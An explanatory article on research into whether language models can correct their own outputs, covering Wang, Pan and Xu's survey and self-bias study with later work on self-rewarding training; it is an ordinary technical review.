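# William Yang Wang on Self-Correction and Self-Bias in Language Models

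## The survey of correction methods and its verdict on self-feedback

In research on large language models, self-correction means that a model revises its output using its own feedback. A language model writes text by repeatedly adding a likely continuation, and the result may contain an invented citation, a conclusion that does not follow from the earlier steps, or code that crashes. People can catch such errors and send the text back with comments, but they are slow and cost money. Correction would be nearly free if the model could supply the comments too, and researchers have argued since about 2023 over whether it can. The answer also matters for training, because some developers train models on those of their own outputs that the models scored highest.

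William Yang Wang, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is the last author of two 2024 papers on self-correction in language models. He also founded and runs ChipAgents, which builds AI systems for chip design. *Prof. William Wang*, SEMICON Taiwan's speaker biography for a September 2026 event, lists both posts. Liangming Pan, then a postdoctoral researcher with Wang, led the first paper, a survey of correction methods. Wenda Xu led the second, which found that models overrate their own text, and increasingly so as they revise it.

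### Model, critic and repair

Pan, Saxon and colleagues, in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, split every correction procedure into three roles, which they compare to a patient, a doctor and a treatment. A language model M takes an input x and writes an output ŷ. A critic C reads both and returns feedback c. A refine model R takes all three and returns a revised output. As functions:

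M : X → Y  
C : X × Y → F  
R : X × Y × F → Y

Here X is the set of possible inputs, Y the set of outputs and F the set of possible feedback. The three systems can be a single model given three different prompts, which is called self-correction. If the critic also has no access to tools, search results or the correct answer, it is called intrinsic self-correction.

Suppose x is a request for a program that returns the median of a list of numbers, and M writes one that sorts the list and returns the element in the middle. The program works for lists of odd length, but given 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5. The critic might return 0, meaning "wrong", or a sentence such as "for lists of even length, average the two middle elements". A number is easy to use in training, while the sentence identifies what R needs to fix.

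Pan and colleagues sort the literature by five aspects: what gets corrected, where the feedback comes from, what format it takes, when the correction happens, and how the system uses the feedback. They organize their survey by the timing of the correction.

Correction during training changes M itself. A developer has M write many median programs, uses the critic to filter out the bad ones, and trains M on the rest. The critic can also be a person or a reward model, a second model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. This training makes M less likely to write similar faulty programs in the future, but it doesn't repair the ones already written. It also requires access to M's parameters, which users of closed commercial models do not have.

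Correction during generation does not change M's parameters. In the simplest version, M writes, say, twenty programs to compute a median, the critic scores each one, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This is wasteful because the critic cannot stop a bad program early, and a long output is hard to grade as a whole. Alternatively, the critic can judge each step. If it scores "sort the list" well and "return the middle element" poorly, a search procedure backs up and tries "check whether the length is even". This requires a critic that can judge an unfinished program. Such a critic is hard to find for summaries, which a reader can only really assess once they are complete.

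Pan and colleagues distinguish three forms of correction after generation, all of which start from the finished program. In self-correction, M rereads its own code, comments on it and rewrites it until the result seems good enough or M reaches a set number of rounds. With external feedback, an interpreter runs the program on 1, 2, 3, 4, and the next prompt includes the result, that the program returned 3 where the test expected 2.5. In a debate, several copies of a model each write a program and a justification, read one another's work and revise, usually until they agree.

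The scheme is useful, but its labels for the source of feedback can mislead. Pan and colleagues list STaR, a 2022 training method, among those where the language model supplies its own feedback. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning and then trains on the reasoning that led to the correct answer. The feedback comes from an answer key, so for the question of whether models can catch their own mistakes, STaR belongs with the methods that rely on an outside source, such as the interpreter.

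### "When Does Automated Correction Work?"

That is the title of the short section in which Pan and colleagues give their verdict. They write that intrinsic self-correction "has generally shown disappointing results". Models mostly fail to fix their first mistakes, and their performance often gets worse. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the model's existing knowledge and abilities, which limit the quality of its feedback. The feedback may therefore add nothing, or even lead the model away from a right answer.

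This argument is incomplete. A single attempt can fall short of what a model is able to do, which is why sampling twenty programs and keeping the best can help. Noticing that a program fails on lists of even length may also be easier than writing it correctly. The verdict follows only if the model is also no better at judging than at writing, and only experiments can show whether this is true.

The survey's evidence includes a study of code repair by Olausson and colleagues. Models' repairs to their own programs brought substantial gains only when the feedback came from expert human programmers or from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. This suggests that the quality of feedback limited the gains, at least for models capable enough to use good feedback. Smaller models often failed to improve their text even when given correct feedback.

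The verdict relies most, though, on *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, which Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues posted in October 2023. They used three sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple choice with five options) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from several documents). The model answered, was prompted to review its answer for problems, then answered again using its review. Earlier papers had reported gains from such loops. Huang and colleagues noticed that some of those papers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop the loop, and they ran the procedure both with and without this use of the correct answers.

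| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With the answer key deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
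| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Accuracy always rose above that of the first answer when the loop used the answer key, and never did without it. The gain with the key was almost guaranteed, because a loop that stops whenever the answer is right can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, and even random guessing among the remaining options would raise the score.

The drop in GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, from 75.8% to 38.1%, partly reflects suggestibility. The prompt told the model to find problems, which implied that there were some, and a compliant model will report problems even in a correct answer. Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wordings, but these did not raise accuracy above the first attempt either. The size of the drop depends a good deal on the model and the prompt, but the absence of any gain does not seem to.

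The survey's view of debate comes from the same paper. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine answers in total, reached 83.0% on GSM8K. A simple majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model reached 88.2%. Pan and colleagues therefore attribute the gains from debate mainly to voting, yet they also call debate another successful case of learning through external feedback. If the gains come mainly from voting, there is little sign that any copy learned from another's comments, and it is a stretch to call copies of one model external to each other.

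The survey's verdict on genuinely external feedback is more hopeful, with numerous studies reporting improvements when the feedback is good. But many real applications lack good external feedback, and according to the survey, this limits the approach to tasks such as arithmetic, code generation and semantic parsing (the translation of ordinary sentences into formal queries to a database). Wang's company works on tasks of this kind. His slides for a 2025 chip-design conference, *How Agentic AI is Reinventing Chip Design and Verification* (Wang, 2025), contrast plain language models, whose mistakes propagate, with an agent that "self corrects by producing its own verified feedback". The word "verified" is probably the most important part of that description. In the slides' worked example, an agent with access to simulation results looks for a bug in a chip design, and its edits count as a success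 only if the design then passes its tests. An engineer would call that self-correction because no person steps in, although the test suite is an external critic in the survey's terms.

### A verdict that arrived between two versions

An earlier sentence in the survey seems to contradict this verdict. Pan and colleagues write that self-feedback "has proven effective in multiple studies", especially where external feedback is scarce, and they cite two studies. In the first, SelFee's developers used examples written by a stronger model to train a model to criticise and revise its answers. In the second, Yan and colleagues used a separately trained model as the critic, and the survey's own table of methods lists their work under external feedback. So neither study shows an ordinary model improving its work just because a prompt asked it to. The sentence is consistent with the verdict only if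 "self-feedback" there covers much more than intrinsic self-correction.

The history of the text probably explains the mismatch. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) first posted *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* as a preprint in August 2023, with a subtitle that promised a survey of "diverse self-correction strategies". In the journal version of May 2024 these became "automated correction strategies". The preprint used "self-correction" for almost any revision without a human in the loop, interpreters and search engines included, while the abstract of the journal version reserves the word for feedback that the model itself produces. (The old usage survives in the journal's conclusion, which still describes a survey of "self-correcting large language models with automated feedback".)

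The preprint's outline has no section on when correction works, but the preprint already contained parts of the verdict: the remark that a model's limitations constrain its feedback, the finding on code repair, and the observation that the best performance often requires external signals. The tone changed more. In August 2023, the discussion of open problems opened with models' "remarkable capability for self-analysis and self-improvement", for which only a theory was lacking. By May 2024, the corresponding passage opened by calling it "still an ongoing debate" whether models can correct themselves without external feedback at all. The six studies cited for the disappointing results all appeared in October and November 2023, after the preprint. This was an ordinary and creditable change of mind in response to new experiments, and readers who know only the preprint have missed it.

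Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, most of them at Penn State University, independently came to much the same conclusion in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). Prompted by contradictions in the literature, they looked at how the successful papers had got their results. As Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* recounts, many of those papers had used a simple or poor prompt for the model's first answer, which almost any second pass would then improve. Other papers had used tasks where wrong answers were easy to spot. Kamoi named error detection as the bottleneck. His team also found that correction tended to work when the model had external tools or was trained on data made for the purpose.

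Under the critique of weak first prompts, a gain over a careless first draft is little evidence that self-criticism works, a problem that Huang and colleagues' table cannot show. A second pass uses extra computation and often brings extra instructions, so a fair comparison gives the first attempt the same instructions and the same amount of computation.

### What has changed since

All of these results come from models of 2023 and early 2024, under prompts that asked for a review. Researchers have since better explained why intrinsic self-correction failed, and have produced models that do it with some success.

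Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) bears on the claim that a lack of knowledge caused the failures. Tsui planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own half-written answer, and compared how often the model corrected it. Across fourteen models that had no special training in long reasoning, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%, which is roughly the share of errors that the models could correct in someone else's text but left in their own. Appending the word "Wait" to the faulty text reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

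The word "Wait" contains no information about medians or arithmetic, so for errors of this kind the models already had the knowledge they needed and lacked only something to prompt the correction. Tsui suggests that this is because the human demonstrations used in training are mostly free of errors, so models rarely see a text that goes wrong and then recovers. The finding has limits, because someone chose the planted errors and many were simple. When a model goes wrong because it does not know better, "Wait" cannot help it, and the survey's explanation still holds in those cases.

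Qingjie Zhang and colleagues found what looks like the opposite fault in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (2025). They asked models, including OpenAI's o1 and several of Meta's Llama models, to reconsider their answers. On simple factual questions, the models wavered and abandoned correct answers, partly because the follow-up prompt influenced the new answer more than the original question did. On more complex tasks, the researchers describe failures that resemble human biases, such as overthinking. Repeating the original question after the request to reconsider reduced these failures, as did fine-tuning on a few examples.

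The models in these two studies corrected themselves too little unless asked to, and then they corrected too much. In both cases, whether they revised an answer depended more on cues in the text than on whether it contained an error. This also explains GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA better than missing knowledge does, since the model had answered most of those questions correctly one prompt earlier.

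If the trouble lies partly in habits left by training, different training should help, and it has. Communications of the ACM mentions SCoRe, a two-stage method from Google DeepMind that uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Aviral Kumar and colleagues described it in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Rewarding a correct second attempt tends to fail because the model learns to give its best answer first and then change nothing. SCoRe's first stage therefore trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the model would have written before this training. The second stage rewards both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy originally fell from 52.6% on the first attempt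 to 41.4% on the second. After SCoRe training, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%.

A rise of 4.4 points is modest, and most of the overall improvement comes from the better first attempt. Still, revision now raises the score instead of lowering it. The model had no tools or answer key when it revised its work, so this is intrinsic self-correction in the strict sense.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a related effect without a separate second attempt. Its R1-Zero model was rewarded essentially for correct final answers, and during training it began to go back and re-examine earlier steps in its reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. That increase does not separate the effect of revision from the other effects of longer reasoning, so it does not measure self-correction. But leading developers now routinely train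 their models in similar ways, and the blanket claim that language models cannot correct their own reasoning is out of date.

The survey's distinction between internal and external feedback still applies to SCoRe and R1-Zero, but the outside information now enters during training instead of during revision. Both depended on rewards that came from comparing answers with known correct ones, and training on these rewards teaches the model when revising helps. This works for mathematics and code, where a checker exists. Pan told Communications of the ACM that the hardest part is getting accurate feedback, and the article cites open-ended dialogue as a case where even defining a mistake is difficult. Translation has a milder form of the same problem, since one sentence can have many good renderings and no test suite can identify the bad ones. A developer who wants automatic feedback on such text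 often has little to use except a model's own assessment of it.

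## How the 2024 study measured self-bias

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, tested how accurate such self-assessments are. They started from a contradiction in earlier results. In 2023 Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, and reported very large gains on some tasks. GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6 for dialogue responses and from 3.8 to 36.2 for reversing the sentiment of a text, according to figures reprinted in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026). The gains on reasoning tasks were smaller, and Huang and colleagues later found none when the model did not have access to the answer key.

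Xu and colleagues' explanation is that models misjudge their own text. A loop that relies on the model's judgement can be expected to help only if that judgement is roughly right. If the model overrates its work, the loop will keep changes that are not improvements. To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues had to measure how much models overrate their own text.

### Write, criticise, rewrite, compare

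For translation, the self-refinement loop they studied works like this:

1. The model translates a sentence.
2. The same model reads the source and its translation and lists the errors, giving the location, type and severity of each. Xu and colleagues convert the list into a score, taking off 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one, down to a minimum of -25.
3. The model reads the source, the translation and the list of errors, and writes a new translation.
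4. The model lists the errors in the new translation. The new translation replaces the old one only if it gets a higher score.

The loop then returns to step 2 until it has run for a set number of rounds. In each round, the model receives only the latest text and feedback. The prompts contain a few worked examples but no reference translation for the sentence being translated, so this is intrinsic self-correction.

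The comparison in step 4 keeps the model's own score from falling, even if the translation gets worse. The loop would be safe if the model judged its translations accurately, because at worst it would reject every rewrite and keep its first attempt.

### Bias and distance skewness

Self-bias is the average amount by which the model's score for its own output exceeds the output's true quality. For n outputs:

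Bias = (1/n) Σᵢ (E[θ̂ᵢ] − θᵢ)

Here θ̂ᵢ is the model's score for output i, E[θ̂ᵢ] is that score's expected value, and θᵢ is the output's true quality, as scored on the same scale by a human rater or a fixed rule. A positive bias means the model overrates its own output, and a negative bias means it underrates it. On the translation scale, the bias can range from -25 to 25.

Bias therefore grows from one round to the next by the rise in the model's own score minus the rise in true quality. If the model's score for its translations and their true quality both rise by six points, the bias does not change.

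An average can hide a lopsided pattern. Suppose a model underrates three translations by one point each and overrates a fourth by three points. The bias is zero, although the model's errors are not evenly balanced: it is usually a little too harsh and occasionally far too generous. Xu and colleagues therefore add a second statistic, distance skewness, which they take from the statisticians Gábor Székely and Tamás Móri:

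dSkew = 1 − Σᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σᵢⱼ |xᵢ + xⱼ − 2γ|

The x's are the gaps between the model's scores and true quality, γ is the centre (here zero), and both sums run over all pairs of gaps, including each gap paired with itself. The top sum adds up the distances between the two gaps in each pair. The bottom sum does the same after flipping the sign of one gap in each pair. If the gaps are symmetric around zero, flipping their signs leaves the same set of gaps, so the two sums are equal and the skewness is 0. If the model is wrong by the same amount in the same direction every time, the top sum is 0 and the skewness is 1. For the four translations above, the sums are 24 and 36, so the skewness is 1 − 24/36 = 1/3.

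A model that underrates everything gets the same skewness as one that overrates everything by the same amounts, so skewness means little without the bias value.

Readers can practise the arithmetic on one of the paper's examples, a Yoruba sentence about "4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that used to be diabetic". GPT-4 translated the sentence and then rewrote its translation twice.

| Version | GPT-4's wording | Human score | GPT-4's score | Gap |
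|---|---|---|---|---|
| First translation | "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | -11 | -11 | 0 |
| First rewrite | "four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | -12 | -10 | 2 |
| Second rewrite | "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | -11 | 0 | 11 |

The bias is (0 + 2 + 11) / 3 = 4.33. For the skewness, the gaps differ from one another by 2, 9 and 11, and each pair counts twice, so the numerator is 2 × (2 + 9 + 11) = 44. In the denominator, the gaps paired with themselves give 0 + 4 + 22 and the other pairs give 2 × (2 + 11 + 13), for a total of 78. The skewness is 1 − 44/78, or about 0.44. These values only illustrate the formulas, because the study averages over many sentences in the same round, not over successive versions of one sentence.

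The example is also a fair picture of how the loop goes wrong. GPT-4 preferred the first rewrite by one point when the human rater thought it one point worse. It then gave a perfect score to a translation that still has the wrong animal, the wrong age and the medical history backwards. (It could have been worse. In the paper's opening figure, a model's final version of the same sentence is about "four sugar-free sodas".)

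### Three tasks

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini, and three with downloadable weights: Meta's LLaMA2, Mistral's Mixtral and DeepSeek's DeepSeekMoE. All six did the translation task, but the results for the other two tasks cover only GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

Each model translated 100 sentences into English from each of Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Xu and colleagues avoided pairs such as Chinese to English because GPT-4 was already close to human level on them, which left little for revision to improve. The point deductions in step 2 come from MQM, a scoring scheme for human raters.

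Paying people to rate every translation in every round would have been too expensive, so the study used BLEURT as a substitute for true quality. BLEURT is a trained metric that scores a translation from roughly 0 to 1 by comparing it with a human reference translation. Xu and colleagues converted these scores to the MQM scale by matching ranks, because simple rescaling would wrongly equate a BLEURT score of 0.8 with an MQM score of -5. They took 28,125 translations from a 2022 research contest that had both BLEURT scores and human MQM scores, and sorted each set of scores. For example, a BLEURT score higher than 30% of the contest's BLEURT scores was converted to the MQM score higher than 30% of its human scores.

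This conversion keeps the translations in the same order, but the size of the measured bias depends on whether a mapping learned from the contest also holds for Yoruba or Igbo. The measured growth in bias depends less on this, because every round uses the same mapping.

Averaged over the four languages, all six models overrated their translations, and the overrating grew with further rounds. GPT-4 and Gemini overrated theirs less than GPT-3.5 and the three open models did. When Xu and colleagues followed GPT-4 and Gemini for ten rounds, the models' own scores kept rising but their BLEURT scores did not improve. Gemini's translations from Javanese were a partial exception. Gemini underrated them at first, so its skewness fell as its own scores rose towards the BLEURT values, then rose again once its scores had passed those values.

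In the second task, the models had to write a text for each of 100 word lists, including all of the roughly 30 words on the list, such as "toddler", "plaster", "headphone" and "priest". True quality is 1 if a text search finds every word and 0 otherwise, and the model's own score is 1 if it reports no missing words. The bias is therefore the share of texts that the model wrongly passes minus the share that it wrongly fails.

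GPT-4 began with a higher bias than GPT-3.5, even though it used every required word in roughly 40% of its first texts and GPT-3.5 did so in only about 2%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the errors, since one or two missing words among 30 are hard to spot, whereas GPT-3.5 and Gemini left out more words, which made their errors more obvious. GPT-3.5's bias rose sharply around the fifth round, when its true coverage had reached 20%. From then on, neither GPT model's coverage improved much. A high self-bias may therefore mean only that a model's remaining mistakes are subtle, not that it is a poor critic in general.

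Some of the bias on this task may also come from different standards for what counts as a match. In a sample text by GPT-4, the mother "was removing the snow", although the word on the list was "remove". A strict text search would count that word as missing. Xu and colleagues requested exact matches when they asked for the text, but they asked the critic only to list "all missing concepts". A critic that accepts "removing" is arguably applying a looser standard, but this affects the bias statistic in the same way as overlooking a missing word.

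The third task was 100 competition problems from MATH, with a score of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The design of this task changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, which Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) posted as *Perils of Self-Feedback*, the model wrote ten further solutions and took the most common answer, without criticising its solutions. If the current answer matched the common one, it scored 1. If not, it scored 0 and the common answer replaced it. An answer that has just won this vote will probably win the next one too, so this score tends to rise whether or not the answer is right. In the revised version, which Xu and colleagues published in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the model gives feedback on its own step-by-step solution, and the vote appears only in an appendix. Bias and skewness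 rose under both designs.

The acceptance rule makes the rise in bias on the word and maths tasks almost inevitable. With scores of 0 and 1, the loop accepts a rewrite only when the model's verdict changes from 0 to 1. The verdict minus the true score is therefore 0 or -1 before the change, and 1 or 0 after it. If the model always gives the same text the same verdict, an accepted rewrite can only raise the bias or leave it unchanged. The bias stays constant only if every accepted rewrite turns a faulty text into a correct one. That standard is demanding, and a loop that falls short of it can still be worth running, as GPT-3.5's was when its coverage rose from 2% to 20% while its bias grew.

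The three tasks therefore only partly answer the original puzzle. Bias grew both in translation, where revision achieved nothing, and in the word task, where it helped. The study also left out dialogue and sentiment reversal, where Self-Refine had reported some of its largest gains. Xu and colleagues show that overrating generally accompanies self-refinement, but their explanation also requires overrating to be milder on the tasks where self-refinement works, which they do not show.

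### The human check

For Yoruba, Xu and colleagues also compared the models' scores with those of a graduate student, who marked the errors in 50 first translations and 50 tenth-round translations from each of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The student used the reference translations and the same scoring scheme as the models.

| Model and round | Human score | Model's own score | Bias | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
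| GPT-4, start | -15.0 | -6.92 | 8.06 | 0.452 |
| GPT-4, after ten rounds | -15.1 | -0.52 | 14.6 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5, start | -22.2 | -2.61 | 19.6 | 0.803 |
| GPT-3.5, after ten rounds | -21.9 | -0.03 | 21.9 | 0.885 |
| Gemini, start | -17.3 | -8.92 | 9.62 (8.4 from the scores) | 0.455 or 0.355 |
| Gemini, after ten rounds | -18.3 | -0.72 | 17.6 | 0.766 |

The study's best evidence is that after ten rounds, GPT-4's translations were as bad as at the start, with the equivalent of three major errors per sentence, while the average score GPT-4 gave them had risen by 6.4 points to -0.52. Since no score can be higher than 0, that average means GPT-4 found a major error in at most about one translation in ten, so its feedback gave it almost nothing to correct.

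GPT-3.5's bias grew by only 2.3 points, but its scores had little room to rise. It started by scoring its own translations at -2.61, while the student scored them at -22.2. A small increase in bias therefore doesn't show better judgement, and growth in bias is a poor way to rank the models.

Gemini's starting figures are inconsistent. Its own score of -8.92 and the human score of -17.3 imply a bias of 8.4, but the paper reports 9.62. The skewness is 0.455 in the main table and 0.355 in the appendix. Both versions that Xu and colleagues posted online contain the same mismatches. If 9.62 is right and the human score is wrong, it should have been about -18.5, and Gemini's translations stayed at about the same quality instead of getting a point worse. Either way, the bias rose by eight or nine points, so the main finding holds.

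Xu and colleagues tested whether the rising scores were an artefact of badly formatted feedback, since a model that stops listing errors in the expected format might appear to have found none. They had 1,200 pieces of feedback checked by hand, 100 from each of the six models in the first round and 100 from each in the fifth. Five of the models followed the format at least 97% of the time. Gemini followed it 93% of the time in both rounds, because it refused to respond to seven sentences it treated as sensitive. These refusals were equally common in both rounds, so they cannot explain the rise in scores.

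The human ratings are limited evidence. They all come from one student, and Xu and colleagues do not say whether the student knew which round a translation came from. Annotation took six hours in total, according to the paper, which allows at most 72 seconds for each of these 300 translations. A one-point change, such as Gemini's apparent decline, could easily be noise. The student is much less likely to have missed a six-point improvement in GPT-4's translations, particularly since the BLEURT scores didn't show one either. The study relies on BLEURT alone for the other three languages, and for the open models in all four.

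The study's models also date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how large the bias is in current models. Later models still improved little without feedback. In *RefineBench* (2025), a benchmark that grades answers against checklists, most models' scores stayed the same or fell by up to 2.5 percentage points over several turns of unaided revision. Commercial reasoning models gained between 0 and 2.6 points, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 31.3%. With explicit feedback about what to fix, most models improved a great deal, and some had nearly perfect answers by the fifth turn. These figures measure only the quality of the answers, so they do not show whether the newer models also rated their revisions as better, as GPT-4 did in the diabetic rats example.

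## Why self-bias grows and what reduces it

The self-refinement loop keeps only rewrites that raise the model's own score, so every accepted rewrite that leaves true quality unchanged widens the gap between score and quality. Scoring mistakes are enough to cause this, even if the model does not favour its own work.

### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a model writes k equally good translations of one sentence and scores each. The scores have normally distributed random errors with a mean of zero. Keeping the translation with the highest score does not improve quality, but it selects the score with the largest error in the model's favour. That error averages 0 for k = 1, 1.03 standard deviations for k = 4 and 2.07 for k = 32.

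This is only an illustration, but its judge has no bias on average, and the winning score is still too high. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved more generally that anyone making a business decision who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased.

The refinement loop works similarly. After ten rounds, it has compared up to eleven drafts and kept the one with the highest score. If all eleven are equally good, the largest scoring error is expected to be 1.59 standard deviations. GPT-4's average score for its Yoruba translations rose by 6.4 points over ten rounds. Selection alone could explain that rise if the scoring errors had a standard deviation of about four points, which is less than the deduction for one major error. This estimate is rough because rewrites are not random draws.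 The model writes each one to remove the errors it has just listed, so if it lists the wrong errors, a rewrite can raise the score without fixing the translation.

In practice the candidates also differ in quality, and then some of the gain is real. If quality and scoring error are independent and normal, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e, and m is the expected top value from above (1.03 for k = 4), choosing the highest score gives:

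Gain in true quality = m σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)  
Rise in bias = m σ_e² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

If both standard deviations are three points and k = 4, the winner is on average 2.2 points better than a random candidate, and the model overrates it by 2.2 points more than it overrates a random one. So bias can grow while the output really improves, as in the word task.

Xu and colleagues tested this kind of selection because self-rewarding depends on it. Three open models each wrote k translations of every Yoruba sentence and picked the one they scored highest. The table compares the bias of the chosen translations with the top error in the illustration.

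| Candidates (k) | Expected top error (standard deviations) | DeepSeekMoE bias | Mixtral bias | LLaMA2-7B bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

The bias rises throughout, except for Mixtral's dip at k = 4, which may be noise or a real gain in quality. LLaMA2-7B's bias flattens at the end, probably because the scores it gave were approaching the maximum of 0. Given that maximum, a bias of 20.9 means the translations it picked from 32 candidates had an average true score of -20.9 or lower, equivalent to at least four major errors per sentence.

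Selection does not explain the first row, though. All three models overrated their translations heavily before there was anything to choose between.

### From selection to training

Xu and colleagues selected translations but did not train any models. They expected that training on the selected translations would increase the bias further.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, compares several sources of reward for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In this training, the model writes 16 answers to a problem, and each answer gets a reward. Tan, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, with each source of reward and tested the results on six sets of competition problems.

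| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model as judge of its answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Ensemble of two copies | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Rewards from the model's own judgement halved its accuracy. Of the experiments in the table, this one is closest to Xu and colleagues' test, and its result seems to strongly support their warning. In four further experiments with other models or training data, however, these rewards lowered accuracy once and raised it three times. On simple arithmetic, for example, a smaller Qwen model improved from 41.5% to 48.3%.

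The self-confirming loop is clearer when a model is trained on its most common answer. If most of the 16 answers agree on a wrong result, that result is rewarded, so the model gives it more often and it is more likely to win the next vote. Average accuracy still rose, because the most common answer is often right. But the model's answers also became more consistent, including some of the wrong ones, and the number of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell.

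Tan and colleagues also measured which reward errors do more harm. In the arithmetic task, training on the most common answer ended at 57.6% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 75.4% when they corrected 30% of the rewards wrongly given to incorrect answers, and to 74.8% when they corrected every reward wrongly withheld from a right answer. There may have been many more errors of the first kind to correct, which would make the comparison uneven, but over-rewarding also did more harm in a separate experiment that held the total amount of error fixed. An undeserved reward pushes the model towards a wrong answer, whereas a withheld one weakens the push towards a right answer. Overrating, the bias Xu and colleagues found, is therefore the more harmful error for a self-rewarding model.

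The ensemble reduced the problem without any outside information. Two copies of the model trained on different problems and pooled their answers, and the method gave the most common answer less weight when fewer answers agreed with it. Tan and colleagues then merged the copies into one model. This came surprisingly close to training on correct answers, given that the copies started out identical. The method requires a program to check whether answers agree, which is possible with numbers but mostly not with translations.

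### What the rewrites did improve

Xu and colleagues also scored the Yoruba translations with UniEval, a trained metric that rates separate aspects of a text. Fluency and understandability rose steadily over the rounds of the translation loop for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, although overall quality did not.

The scoring scheme for translations counts bad grammar and awkward style as errors, so some of the rise in the models' own scores may have been justified. It cannot have been much, because the human rater used the same scheme and found no improvement in GPT-4's translations. The change may even be worse for readers who know no Yoruba, because clumsy English warns them that a translation may be wrong, and the loop improves the English without correcting the translation.

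### A critic that has seen the answer

To reduce the bias, Xu and colleagues replaced the model's feedback on its own output with feedback from InstructScore, an evaluation model that Xu, Pan, Wang and others had built in 2023. InstructScore compares a translation with the human reference and identifies the location, type and severity of each error. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini received this information but no corrections, and rewrote their translations for five rounds. The BLEURT scores of all three rose consistently.

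The diabetic mice make a good test case, since GPT-4's own feedback had left that translation at -11 after two rewrites.

| Version | GPT-4's wording | Human score | InstructScore's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First translation | "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | -11 | -10 |
| First rewrite | "four mice without diabetes that were diabetic" | -2 | -6 |
| Second rewrite | "4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that were diabetic" | -1 | -1 |

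GPT-4 was evidently able to produce a nearly correct translation once it was told where the errors were, so the experiment shows that models can repair errors that a critic points out correctly. Whether such a critic is available in practice remains untested, because the feedback relied on a reference translation, which people who need a translation do not have.

There are two further reasons for caution. BLEURT compares translations with the same reference that InstructScore was given, so a rewrite that merely moves closer to the reference's wording also scores better. In the example, GPT-4's opening changed from "At this point, we have" to the reference's "We now have", which hardly corrects an error. The lower bias in this experiment is also InstructScore's, measured as the gap between its ratings and the true quality. GPT-4 did not become a better judge of its own work, since InstructScore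 replaced it as the rater.

Later research supports the main finding, that outside feedback helps. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large and a small model revised flawed responses with and without feedback. On 1,000 naturalistic examples, the large model resolved 70% of issues without feedback and 89% with it, while the small model resolved 26% and 53%.

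But even very good feedback leaves many errors uncorrected. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at questions from nine tasks. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback with access to the correct answer, the earlier attempts and, if available, a full worked solution. A filter hid the final answer if the feedback contained it. The loop stopped at the first correct answer, so accuracy could not fall.

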